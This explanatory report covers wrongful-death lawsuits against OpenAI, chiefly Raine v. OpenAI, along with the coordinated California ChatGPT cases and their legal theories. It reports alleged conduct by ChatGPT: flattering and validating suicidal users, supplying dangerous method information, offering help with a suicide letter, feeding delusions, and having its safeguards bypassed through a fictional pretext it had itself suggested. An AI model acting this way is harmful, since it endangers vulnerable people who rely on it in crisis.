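| 1. Strict product liability, design defect | GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and its risks outweighed its benefits. |
| 2. Strict product liability, failure to warn | OpenAI knew or should have known of the dangers and did not warn users or parents. |
| 3. Negligence, design defect | A reasonably careful company would have tested more, stopped conversations about self-harm and included age verification and parental controls. |
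| 4. Negligence, failure to warn | A careful company would have given clear age restrictions, warnings about dependence and guidance for parents. |
| 5. Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair and misleading. |
| 6. Wrongful death | The defendants' acts cost Matthew and Maria Raine their son's companionship and future support. |
| 7. Survival action | Adam suffered distress, injury and financial loss before he died. |

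The first two claims do not require proof that OpenAI was careless, but the third and fourth do. The family bases the fifth partly on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. It also alleges that OpenAI, through ChatGPT, in effect practised psychology without a licence and gave a minor mental health counselling without the parental involvement that state law generally requires.

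The Raines want compensation, punitive damages and the return of Adam's subscription fees. They do not name a sum.

### The court orders the family wants

The Raines also ask the court to make OpenAI change ChatGPT. Their complaint requests an order requiring:

- mandatory age verification for ChatGPT users;
- parental consent and parental controls for all users who are minors;
- an automatic end to conversations that discuss methods of suicide or self-harm;
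- reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
- refusals of questions about methods that users cannot get round;
- prominent warnings about psychological dependence;
- an end to marketing ChatGPT to minors without suitable safety disclosures;
- quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

The Los Angeles Times (2025) report on the suit highlighted age verification, parental consent and automatic endings to conversations. "The family wants this to never happen again to anybody else," the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the paper.

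The suit's demand for age verification is its clearest connection to the rollout of age prediction in January 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that Matthew Raine testified to Congress in September 2025, on the day OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction, that ChatGPT had gone from "a homework helper" to "a confidant and then a suicide coach". The order of events shows that OpenAI knew of the demand when it announced the plan, but not that the demand caused the plan.

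OpenAI's age prediction is also narrower than what the Raines requested. They want the company to verify the ages of all ChatGPT users and obtain parents' consent for minors, but age prediction mostly estimates ages and does not require consent.

The family says ChatGPT's memory already contained Adam's age, so his parents cannot attribute his death only to a missing age check. They also argue that OpenAI had no adequate safeguards to apply once it knew a user's age, which is why they ask for refusals, reports to parents and automatic endings to conversations as well as age verification.

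The family's request for these orders depends on its fifth claim, under the Unfair Competition Law. Winning damages only on the other claims would put financial pressure on OpenAI but would not itself require any age check.

### The amended complaint

On 22 October 2025 the Raines filed a *First Amended Complaint*. It keeps the seven claims and the requested orders, and adds an account of how OpenAI changed its rules on self-harm. The family's lawyers compared three versions of the company's written guidelines for how ChatGPT should behave, which OpenAI has called the Model Spec since May 2024.

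OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022 listed self-harm as "inappropriate content" that ChatGPT should refuse to produce, with an answer such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI issued rules under which the model should let users with mental health problems "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation". A revision on 12 February 2025 kept the instruction to continue the conversation. According to the Raines, it also removed self-harm from the list of disallowed content and moved it to a section on taking "extra care in risky situations".

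The Raines say OpenAI deliberately removed a safeguard twice to increase engagement. Their lawyers say the new material changes the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME. OpenAI declined to comment on the specifics and said it continuously refines its systems to protect users, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

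The quoted rules are good evidence of what OpenAI wrote, but the family reads some of them broadly. The Raines say the 2022 guidelines banned any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote defines self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. That definition would not clearly cover a teenager writing that he felt suicidal. The amended complaint acknowledges that the February 2025 version still said the model must not encourage or enable self-harm. The family's press summary, *News Alert* (2025), omits this and presents the prohibition as downgraded to caution.

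The amended complaint is also not fully consistent about when the old rule ended. Its history of the guidelines says OpenAI dropped mandatory refusal in May 2024, but its design-defect claim says February 2025. It also keeps the earlier allegation that the rushed Model Spec told ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. Distinguishing between discussing suicidal feelings and supplying dangerous information might reconcile some of these statements, but the family often doesn't make that distinction.

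The Raines argue that ChatGPT's replies to Adam followed a pattern set by the February revision, which was to acknowledge the user's emotion, reassure, and continue the conversation. One of their examples is its offer to help him with a letter to his parents. The pattern resembles the revision's instructions, but the revision also barred the model from normalising harmful behaviour, so the offer may equally have broken OpenAI's rules. Whether it followed or broke them matters to the charge of intentional misconduct, because it is worse for a company to order a harmful reply than to fail to prevent one.

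The family also points to the increase in Adam's use of ChatGPT after the February revision. According to the *News Alert*, he had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, 1.6% of them containing self-harm language. By March he had 200 a day, 11% with such language, and by April 300 a day, 17% with it. The increase could also have had other causes, including Adam's worsening condition.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the moderation counts. Seventeen per cent of 300 is about 50 a day, but the original complaint reported just over 20 flags a week in April. The two figures must measure different things, and a court would need to know how the lawyers defined each.

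The strongest new evidence may be a post OpenAI published on the day the Raines first sued. In it, the company wrote that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It said ChatGPT might point to a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. This closely resembles what the Raines say happened to Adam. They nevertheless call the explanation a distraction from the rule changes, and say that ChatGPT often gave him no warning even at the start of an exchange.

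The Raines also dismiss the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after they sued. They object that parents have to find and activate the controls, that OpenAI still does not verify ages, and that a minor can open an account without a parent's consent. They allege that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide, but according to a Bloomberg report in Carrier Management (2025), parents can receive an alert if OpenAI's system determines that a teenager may be in distress.

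In two other criticisms, the family indicates what it would consider adequate. It wants OpenAI to restore mandatory refusal, and it cites an open letter of 17 September 2025 in which clinicians proposed a standard reply to anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts. In that reply, ChatGPT would say that it is not human and cannot give the support needed, and would urge the user to contact someone they trust or, in the United States, to call or text 988.

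### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy and denying responsibility for it. The company wrote that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that his complete chat history makes this clear, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

To support this, OpenAI wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT that for several years before he used it, he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts. It also cited a history of depression and a medication that could make suicidal thoughts worse, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

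The family's own complaint partly confirms this history, quoting Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI presents his earlier suffering as evidence that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The Raines say that ChatGPT made a vulnerable boy's condition worse and helped him act on his suicidal thoughts, which could be true even if he was already at high risk.

OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family does not deny that ChatGPT did this repeatedly. Their complaint mentions crisis resources and "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", and according to a feature in the Oman Observer, Matthew Raine saw helpline messages "again and again" in the logs.

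The exact number of warnings is uncertain. The Washington Post counted 74 suicide warnings in account data from the family's lawyers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI may have reached its higher figure by including suggestions to talk to someone Adam trusted. Neither total shows what ChatGPT wrote afterwards. The Raines allege that it supplied dangerous information a few messages later, which would make the referrals a weak safeguard.

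OpenAI also wrote that in his last days and weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to others, including people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Carrier Management reported that, by his account, they did not respond to his cries for help. The complaint quotes one such message, in which Adam wrote that he had tried to let his mother notice an injury and she had not remarked on it. The Raines also cite ChatGPT's reply that he was not invisible to it, which they regard as an attempt to take his mother's place. Adam's messages are a distressed teenager's descriptions of other people's behaviour, and those people may remember it differently.

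OpenAI's other main argument was that Adam misused ChatGPT. *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports the company's argument that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the event, the harm resulted at least partly from how Adam used ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the filing lists "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Headlines that OpenAI "blames" Adam's misuse simplify its position somewhat, because the company first denies that ChatGPT caused the death and argues misuse as an alternative if a court finds otherwise.

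The argument rests on ChatGPT's terms of use. OpenAI cited these rules and warnings:

- Users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian.
- Users must follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", in the wording quoted by PC Gamer.
- Users may not bypass ChatGPT's safeguards.
- Users should not rely on its answers without checking them, a warning that also appears on a help page.

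It also relied on a clause in the terms that limits its liability, Booth reported.

This defence conflicts with the family's demands most directly over parental permission. OpenAI had made permission a condition of use but did not check with parents. The Raines ask the court to make OpenAI enforce the condition itself, while OpenAI, in its answer, treats compliance as the user's responsibility.

The quoted messages support both sides on whether Adam bypassed safeguards. He got an answer by stating a fictional purpose after ChatGPT had first pointed him to help. But ChatGPT had also suggested such a purpose to him, and it had months of messages showing that he was at risk. Even if the facts behind OpenAI's defences are accurate, that does not settle whether any of them succeeds in law.

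### The family's reply and the sealed transcripts

Edelson called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and argues that Adam broke its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management reported. He also said the company had not adequately addressed the family's concerns, according to TechCrunch.

His point about programming is strongest for conversations about suicidal feelings. OpenAI's terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, but in its Model Spec OpenAI instructed the model to stay and listen when a user was in distress. A user who kept talking at the model's prompting could hardly have known he was misusing it. The point is weaker for requests about suicide methods, because the Model Spec prohibited the model from enabling self-harm.

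OpenAI explained its approach in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day it filed. It expressed sympathy for the Raines and wrote that it had to respond to "specific and serious allegations". It said the original complaint contained selective portions of Adam's chats that needed more context. It also said it had given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them, and had limited the sensitive material it quoted openly.

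The family's own filings give this criticism some support. In the original complaint, the lawyers quoted ChatGPT's last reply to Adam but omitted a passage asking him to talk "before you lean into anything final". They included the passage in the amended complaint as an example of ChatGPT prolonging the conversation. A reader could also see it as a late and inadequate attempt to make him pause. It does not change the help ChatGPT had already given him in the same conversation.

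OpenAI updated its statement on 17 December 2025 to say that the Raines had chosen to keep only a selected part of the transcripts under seal, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

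## The other death suits and the joint California proceeding

On 6 November 2025, ten weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against the company in California state courts. The suits were filed for six adults and one teenager (Fortune, 2025). Four of them had died by suicide. The other three blamed ChatGPT for delusions, and two of those three also blamed it for suicidal thoughts.

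More families sued over the following year. By December 2026, a San Francisco judge was handling 33 suits against the company together, though not all of them concerned a death.

### Who died, and when their families sued

Some suits carry the name of a relative or a bank acting for an estate. The table gives that name in brackets.

| Group | Person who died | Filed | Court | What the plaintiffs allege | On file on 20 January 2026 |
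|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | Adam Raine, 16 | 26 August 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | ChatGPT gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from seeking his mother's help. | Yes |
| Minors | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | ChatGPT caused addiction and depression, then gave him information about suicide. | Yes |
| Minors | Mathias Habib, 15 | 14 October 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. | No |
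| Young adults | Sam Nelson, 19 (*Turner-Scott*) | By 12 May 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice about drugs before a fatal overdose. | No |
| Young adults | Zane Shamblin, 23 | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | ChatGPT caused mental illness and encouraged his suicide. | Yes |
| Young adults | A Canadian woman, 24 | 11 June 2026 | California state court | ChatGPT encouraged her suicidal thoughts. | No |
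| Young adults | Joshua Enneking, 26 | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | ChatGPT gave him dangerous information, and OpenAI alerted nobody when he described his plans. | Yes |
| Older adults | Austin Gordon, 40 (*Gray*) | January 2026 | Los Angeles Superior Court | ChatGPT contributed to his suicide through long, emotional conversations. | Yes |
| Older adults | Joseph Ceccanti, 48 (*Fox*) | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | ChatGPT caused delusions and suicidal thoughts. | Yes |
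| Older adults | Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | December 2025 | Federal court, San Francisco | ChatGPT fed delusions that led him to kill his mother and himself. | Yes |
| Killed by a ChatGPT user | Suzanne Adams, 83 (*First County Bank*) | December 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | ChatGPT convinced her son that she was a threat to him. | Yes |
| Killed by a ChatGPT user | Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, including children | 29 April 2026, with more suits by September | Federal court, San Francisco (the April suits) | OpenAI gave the attacker a defective product and did not report her to the police. | No |
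| Killed by a ChatGPT user | Tiru Chabba, an adult | May 2026 | Federal court, northern Florida | ChatGPT encouraged the Florida State University gunman. | No |

In October 2026 the parents of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle also sued. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication before she died of an epileptic seizure.

At least eight of these death suits were on file when OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. One concerned Suzanne Adams, who was killed by a ChatGPT user. The other seven concerned people who had used ChatGPT themselves, five adults and two minors. By December 2026, the suits concerned at least eleven such users, three of them under 18. These counts are minimums because the 33 suits in San Francisco may include other deaths.

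The "several wrongful death lawsuits" that CNBC mentioned in January were therefore mostly about adults. Age prediction restricts ChatGPT only for users it classifies as minors, so it addressed a minority of the death suits OpenAI faced at the time.

Joshua Enneking's age in the table is uncertain. The lawyers who filed the November suits summarised them in a petition, published alongside the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), and gave his age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. Other accounts of his death also give 26. The petition lists Hannah Madden, one of the surviving plaintiffs, as 32, so the lawyers may have copied her age into his entry.

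### Amaurie Lacey

Amaurie Lacey died in June 2025, aged 17. His father, Cedric Lacey, alleges that Amaurie turned to ChatGPT for help and that it made him addicted and depressed before giving him information about suicide. Like the other plaintiffs who sued on 6 November, he accuses OpenAI of knowingly releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, Fortune reported. OpenAI called the November cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. The lawyers' petition does not mention age checks. According to the petition, Lacey and the other plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without reasonable guardrails for minors and of failing to warn parents about known dangers. Both accusations could stand even if OpenAI had known that Amaurie was 17.

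### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His family's suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic Roman emperor, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas without being asked. In late March he told it about suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and romanticized ancient deaths.

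Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family with the Social Media Victims Law Center, says the complaint criticises ChatGPT's safeguards as too weak and argues that young people are not mature enough to cope with the chatbot. Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, questions why OpenAI should let ChatGPT talk to children at all. An age check would not resolve his objection, because OpenAI allows users as young as 13. But Mathias was at most 13 in 2023, so he may have started using ChatGPT before reaching the company's minimum age.

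According to The San Francisco Focal, OpenAI argues in the coordinated suits that ChatGPT is a service and therefore falls outside product liability law. That argument does not depend on what happened to Mathias.

Mathias died three months after OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, and after it had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey died before either change. Mathias's last conversations must have been with a newer model, so his family cannot rely only on evidence about how OpenAI built and tested GPT-4o.

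The evidence on causation may also differ. Tech Justice Law, which represents Mathias's family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the court record supports this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue, as it did in Adam Raine's case, that the user was at risk long before turning to ChatGPT.

Charbel Habib told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son Mathias's sessions. Both words might come up often in any long conversation about ancient ethics. ChatGPT's replies after Mathias mentioned suicide are probably more important evidence than this count.

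### The adults who used ChatGPT

Zane Shamblin, who had recently finished a master's degree, died in July 2025 at age 23. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). ChatGPT sent messages that seemed to approve of his suicide as late as two hours before he died.

Joshua Enneking's mother bases her suit partly on the fact that OpenAI made no report to the authorities after her son described the steps he was taking to carry out his plans. ChatGPT had earlier told him that only "imminent plans with specifics" would lead to a report. This complaint concerns how OpenAI responds when any user appears to be in immediate danger, so better age estimates would not address it.

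Joseph Ceccanti, 48, went to the hospital with a psychotic episode that his wife blames on ChatGPT. He later started using the chatbot again, stopped therapy and died in August 2025.

In their petition, the lawyers attributed each of these three deaths, and those of Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, to "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". The shared description made the cases look more alike, which helped the lawyers argue for joining them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, warned that the petition was "a partisan presentation".

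The lawyers also wrote that all eight cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. All eight concern GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed that model over time. Adam died before the sycophantic update of April 2025, and the other four people died at least a month after OpenAI withdrew it. Those four could have used the sycophantic version for a few days, and the chat records should show whether they did.

The later suits concern two more young adults. Tech Justice Law listed *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, the case over Sam Nelson's overdose, as active in May 2026. Nelson was 19, still a teenager but an adult under ChatGPT's age rules. A month later, a Canadian mother sued in California over her 24-year-old daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that the daughter had confided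 in ChatGPT on the night she died and that her mother blames the chatbot's design.

### Deaths of people who were not the users

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. First County Bank, which represents her estate, alleges in a lawsuit that months of conversations with ChatGPT strengthened his paranoid belief that she was a danger to him. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents both the bank and the Raines, describes the suit as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide. The suit also names Microsoft as a defendant.

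The largest group of such suits concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. An 18-year-old killed eight people, including children as young as 12, and then herself. Michigan Public (2026) reported that seven suits, filed on 29 April in federal court in San Francisco, accuse OpenAI of negligence and of providing the attacker with a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT.

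The complaints allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". According to Edelson PC, which filed the suits, a safety team urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, but the leaders overruled the team and only closed the account. The attacker then allegedly opened another account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly the week before the suits.

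By early September, more Tumbler Ridge families had sued, alleging that officials responsible for OpenAI's public relations, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, had overridden the safety team. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this account and accused one of the lawyers of making false claims.

OpenAI is also asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

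These cases add to the deaths that plaintiffs attribute to ChatGPT, and some of the victims were children. But estimating the victims' ages would have made no difference, because someone else was using ChatGPT. The main dispute in the Tumbler Ridge cases is over what OpenAI should do once it notices a possible threat.

### How California joined the cases

California allows one judge to handle similar suits from several counties, a procedure called coordination. The judge decides legal questions the cases share and oversees the exchange of evidence. Each plaintiff still has a separate case, and the cases need not go to trial together.

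On 14 November 2025, eight days after filing suit, the lawyers for the seven November plaintiffs petitioned to coordinate their cases with *Raine*. The Tech Justice Law Project had helped prepare and file *Raine* but no longer represented the family, which left Edelson PC as the Raines' lawyers.

The petitioners argued that the cases had the same defendants, concerned the same product and would require many of the same witnesses. They expected to question at least 20 people from OpenAI, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath, and to obtain terabytes of documents and electronic records. Without coordination, lawyers might have to question the same employee several times, and judges in different counties might reach opposite conclusions on the same legal point.

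They also had to explain why the cases should be coordinated despite differences between the users. They relied on *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), in which a California appeals court favoured coordinating about 600 suits over breast implants, even though the implants differed in manufacturer and design. Coordination was easier to justify for eight suits against one company over one model.

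In December, California's Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, assigned Judge Stephen Murphy to decide whether to coordinate the cases, according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026). Murphy, who was not assigned to rule on OpenAI's liability, held a hearing on 30 January 2026.

OpenAI and Altman supported the petition without accepting any of the allegations. Coordination would let them defend many of the cases before one judge. OpenAI had already asked for a stay, a temporary halt, with a hearing due on 19 February.

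The Raines and First County Bank opposed it. Edelson PC represents both, which is consistent with Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), which mentions objections from "one plaintiffs' lawyer." Murphy's order does not include their reasons, but the Raines had more to lose from a delay than most of the other plaintiffs because their case was the oldest and OpenAI had already filed its answer.

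Daily Journal reported that Murphy granted the petition at the hearing. He signed a written order on 3 February. He found the cases complex enough to need special management and suitable for coordination. He recommended San Francisco as the site and named the appeals court that would review the rulings.

The order also stayed every case until a trial judge took charge of the group. During the stay, the parties could not file motions to force each other to hand over evidence or go forward with challenges to the complaints. They still had to try to settle between themselves any disputes over answers to evidence requests they had already exchanged. Murphy cancelled the hearing on OpenAI's own request for a stay because his order had made it unnecessary.

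The Judicial Council then established the joint proceeding as JCCP No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The proceeding brought together suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

### Why reports counted 10, 12 or 13 cases

The written order covers 12 cases, made up of the eight in the petition and four added in January (*First County Bank*, *DeCruise*, *Gray* and *Jacquez*). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives the same number.

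Daily Journal's count of 13 probably includes *Knowlton v. OpenAI*, which the petitioners had listed in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court before the hearing. Murphy left the case out because he had no information that the petitioners had given proper notice of it, but said they could raise it with the trial judge. The newspaper published its report on 2 February, a day before Murphy signed the order explaining the omission.

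The lowest figure comes from Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026), a legal news report of 12 March, which describes an "initial batch of 10 actions" that the Judicial Council agreed to coordinate. This figure may reflect a later step by the council, but it does not match Murphy's list, and the order is better evidence of which cases he joined.

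None of these numbers counts deaths. Of the eight cases in the petition, five concerned people who had died and three concerned living people.

### The proceeding in December 2026

By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge of the proceeding, which had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal. The Focal is a small local outlet, so its count is less certain than the 12 in Murphy's order, but growth on this scale is plausible. In November 2025 the petitioners were already investigating dozens of other potential claims. By October 2026 Tech Justice Law and its partner firms had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California, and they added four more that month, including *Habib*, Bernard and Hendrix reported.

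Murphy had stayed the cases only until a trial judge took over, so they could resume once Schulman arrived. The parties still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. On 1 December KQED wrote that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. A ruling on that question could affect most of the 33 suits at once, including those involving adults.

In the November 2025 petition, the lawyers expected OpenAI to first ask the judge to dismiss the cases, probably relying in part on the First Amendment's protection of speech. If the cases survived, each side would dispute whether the other's experts were reliable enough to testify. OpenAI would then ask the judge to decide the cases without a trial. The lawyers wrote that no product liability case over harm from a chatbot had yet gone to trial, so Schulman has few earlier decisions to follow.

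The petitioners also argued that coordination could make a settlement easier. In their experience, companies facing many similar injury claims usually settle only after the courts have grouped the cases.

### The Soelberg estate's federal suit

One death suit on file in January 2026 stayed outside the California proceeding. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in San Francisco in December 2025, about three weeks after his mother's estate sued in state court. Different law firms represent the two estates. The son's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that enemies were trying to assassinate him. The estate alleges that ChatGPT then convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

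In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the case, according to Courthouse News. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, from a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which allows a federal court to stand aside when a state court is already handling essentially the same dispute. The two suits share the same defendants and make the same kinds of legal claim. OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of shopping for a favourable court and seeking to be paid twice for the same events.

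Seeborg refused on 13 April. He wrote that the state case might not settle the federal one. A finding that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to harm his mother, he reasoned, would not necessarily answer whether it encouraged him to harm himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The claim that OpenAI failed to warn users depends on which risks the company knew about, and it might have known more about one danger than the other, Daily Journal reported. Seeborg also found that OpenAI "repeatedly" misstated the law by suggesting that the doctrine required him to stand aside.

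Seeborg ruled only on whether two courts could hear related cases at the same time. He did not decide whether the estate's allegations were true, whether ChatGPT was defective, whether it caused either death, or whether product liability law applies to a chatbot. Schulman and Seeborg may each have to answer that last question, and they could disagree.

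## What the families must prove, and OpenAI's legal defences

Most of the families claim both strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and negligence. Strict liability applies only if ChatGPT is a product, while negligence also covers services. Under either claim, a family must also show that ChatGPT helped cause the death.

California law governs most of the suits. The state's courts developed the relevant rules in cases about machinery, cars, hospitals and radio stations, and no California appeals court appears to have applied them to a chatbot yet.

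### Product or service

OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service" in its filings in the California proceeding, National Law Review reported. If Judge Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail. Plaintiffs can respond by citing OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT as a product, as the suit over the Florida State University shooting does, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026).

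When a business supplies both goods and services, California courts ask what the customer mainly wanted. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service. For California, he cites a 1984 decision about taxing programs delivered on punch cards, which gives little guidance on who should pay for an injury.

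A closer precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be different. ChatGPT resembles both because it is software that produces text.

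Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida addressed this problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become deeply attached to the app's characters. Rinkerman reports that Conway held the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

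That distinction would help the Raines with some allegations more than others. ChatGPT's memory and its failure to end conversations about suicide are features of the software, but its factual answers to Adam's questions look more like the contents of a book, so his parents would have to argue that those answers resulted from missing safeguards.

California trial courts have been less willing to apply product liability to social media. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". In October 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge handling the state's social media addiction cases, also ruled that the platforms were not products, but she let the negligence claims continue. That year, a federal judge in California considered each challenged function separately instead of classifying the platforms as a whole.

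A similar ruling on ChatGPT would remove two of the Raines' seven claims and leave their negligence claims in place.

### The two tests for a defective design

Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a family suing in California can prove a design defect in either of two ways.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Because jurors rely on everyday experience to apply the test, the California Supreme Court limited it in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to cases where such experience is enough. Ordinary drivers know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but not how its wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision.

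The Raines can argue that anyone can judge whether a chatbot should offer to help a suicidal 16-year-old write a last letter to his parents. OpenAI can answer that ordinary people have no settled expectations for how a language model should perform over months of conversation, especially one that had been available for less than a year when Adam died. The family's argument seems stronger when applied to particular replies than to the design of the memory feature, which jurors might need experts to explain.

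Under the other test, the plaintiff must first show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a safer design was feasible.

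National Law Review suggests that chatbots may not fit the usual analysis, because no programmer writes each reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. But the families mostly challenge decisions that people at OpenAI made, such as instructing the model to stay in a conversation. And if the burden shifts to OpenAI to justify the design, its inability to explain a reply could hurt its case.

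A California statute in force since January 2026 also prevents AI developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability. It is unclear whether the statute applies to deaths before it took effect.

### An example: age checks as the safer design

If the Raines propose age checks as the safer design, they would first have to show causation. Knowing a user's age protects nobody unless the software then behaves differently, so their proposal must combine an age check with stricter replies for minors. They would need evidence that this version would have treated Adam differently, and that the different treatment would probably have made a difference to him.

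OpenAI can argue that an age check would have added nothing, because ChatGPT's memory already included Adam's age. His parents can reply that ChatGPT was defective because it lacked protections for known minors.

If the jury accepted the family's account of causation, OpenAI would have to justify its design. The arguments might run as follows.

| Factor | The family's argument | OpenAI's possible reply |
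|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the danger | A child could die. | Nobody disputes this. |
| Likelihood | With hundreds of millions of users, even rare failures will reach some teenagers in crisis. | The great majority of teenagers use ChatGPT safely. |
| Feasibility | Identity checks already existed, and OpenAI began rolling out age prediction nine months after Adam died. | A method available in 2026 may not have worked reliably in 2024. |
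| Cost | OpenAI could have afforded it. | Checking every user of a free service is expensive. |
| Disadvantages | Stricter replies for minors would leave adults' access alone. | Adults would give up privacy, some would lose access by mistake, and teenagers might move to less careful chatbots. |

The disadvantages of age checks probably give OpenAI its best argument, although it has since accepted several of them. The strength of its reply on feasibility would depend on internal records of when it first considered age checks and why it waited.

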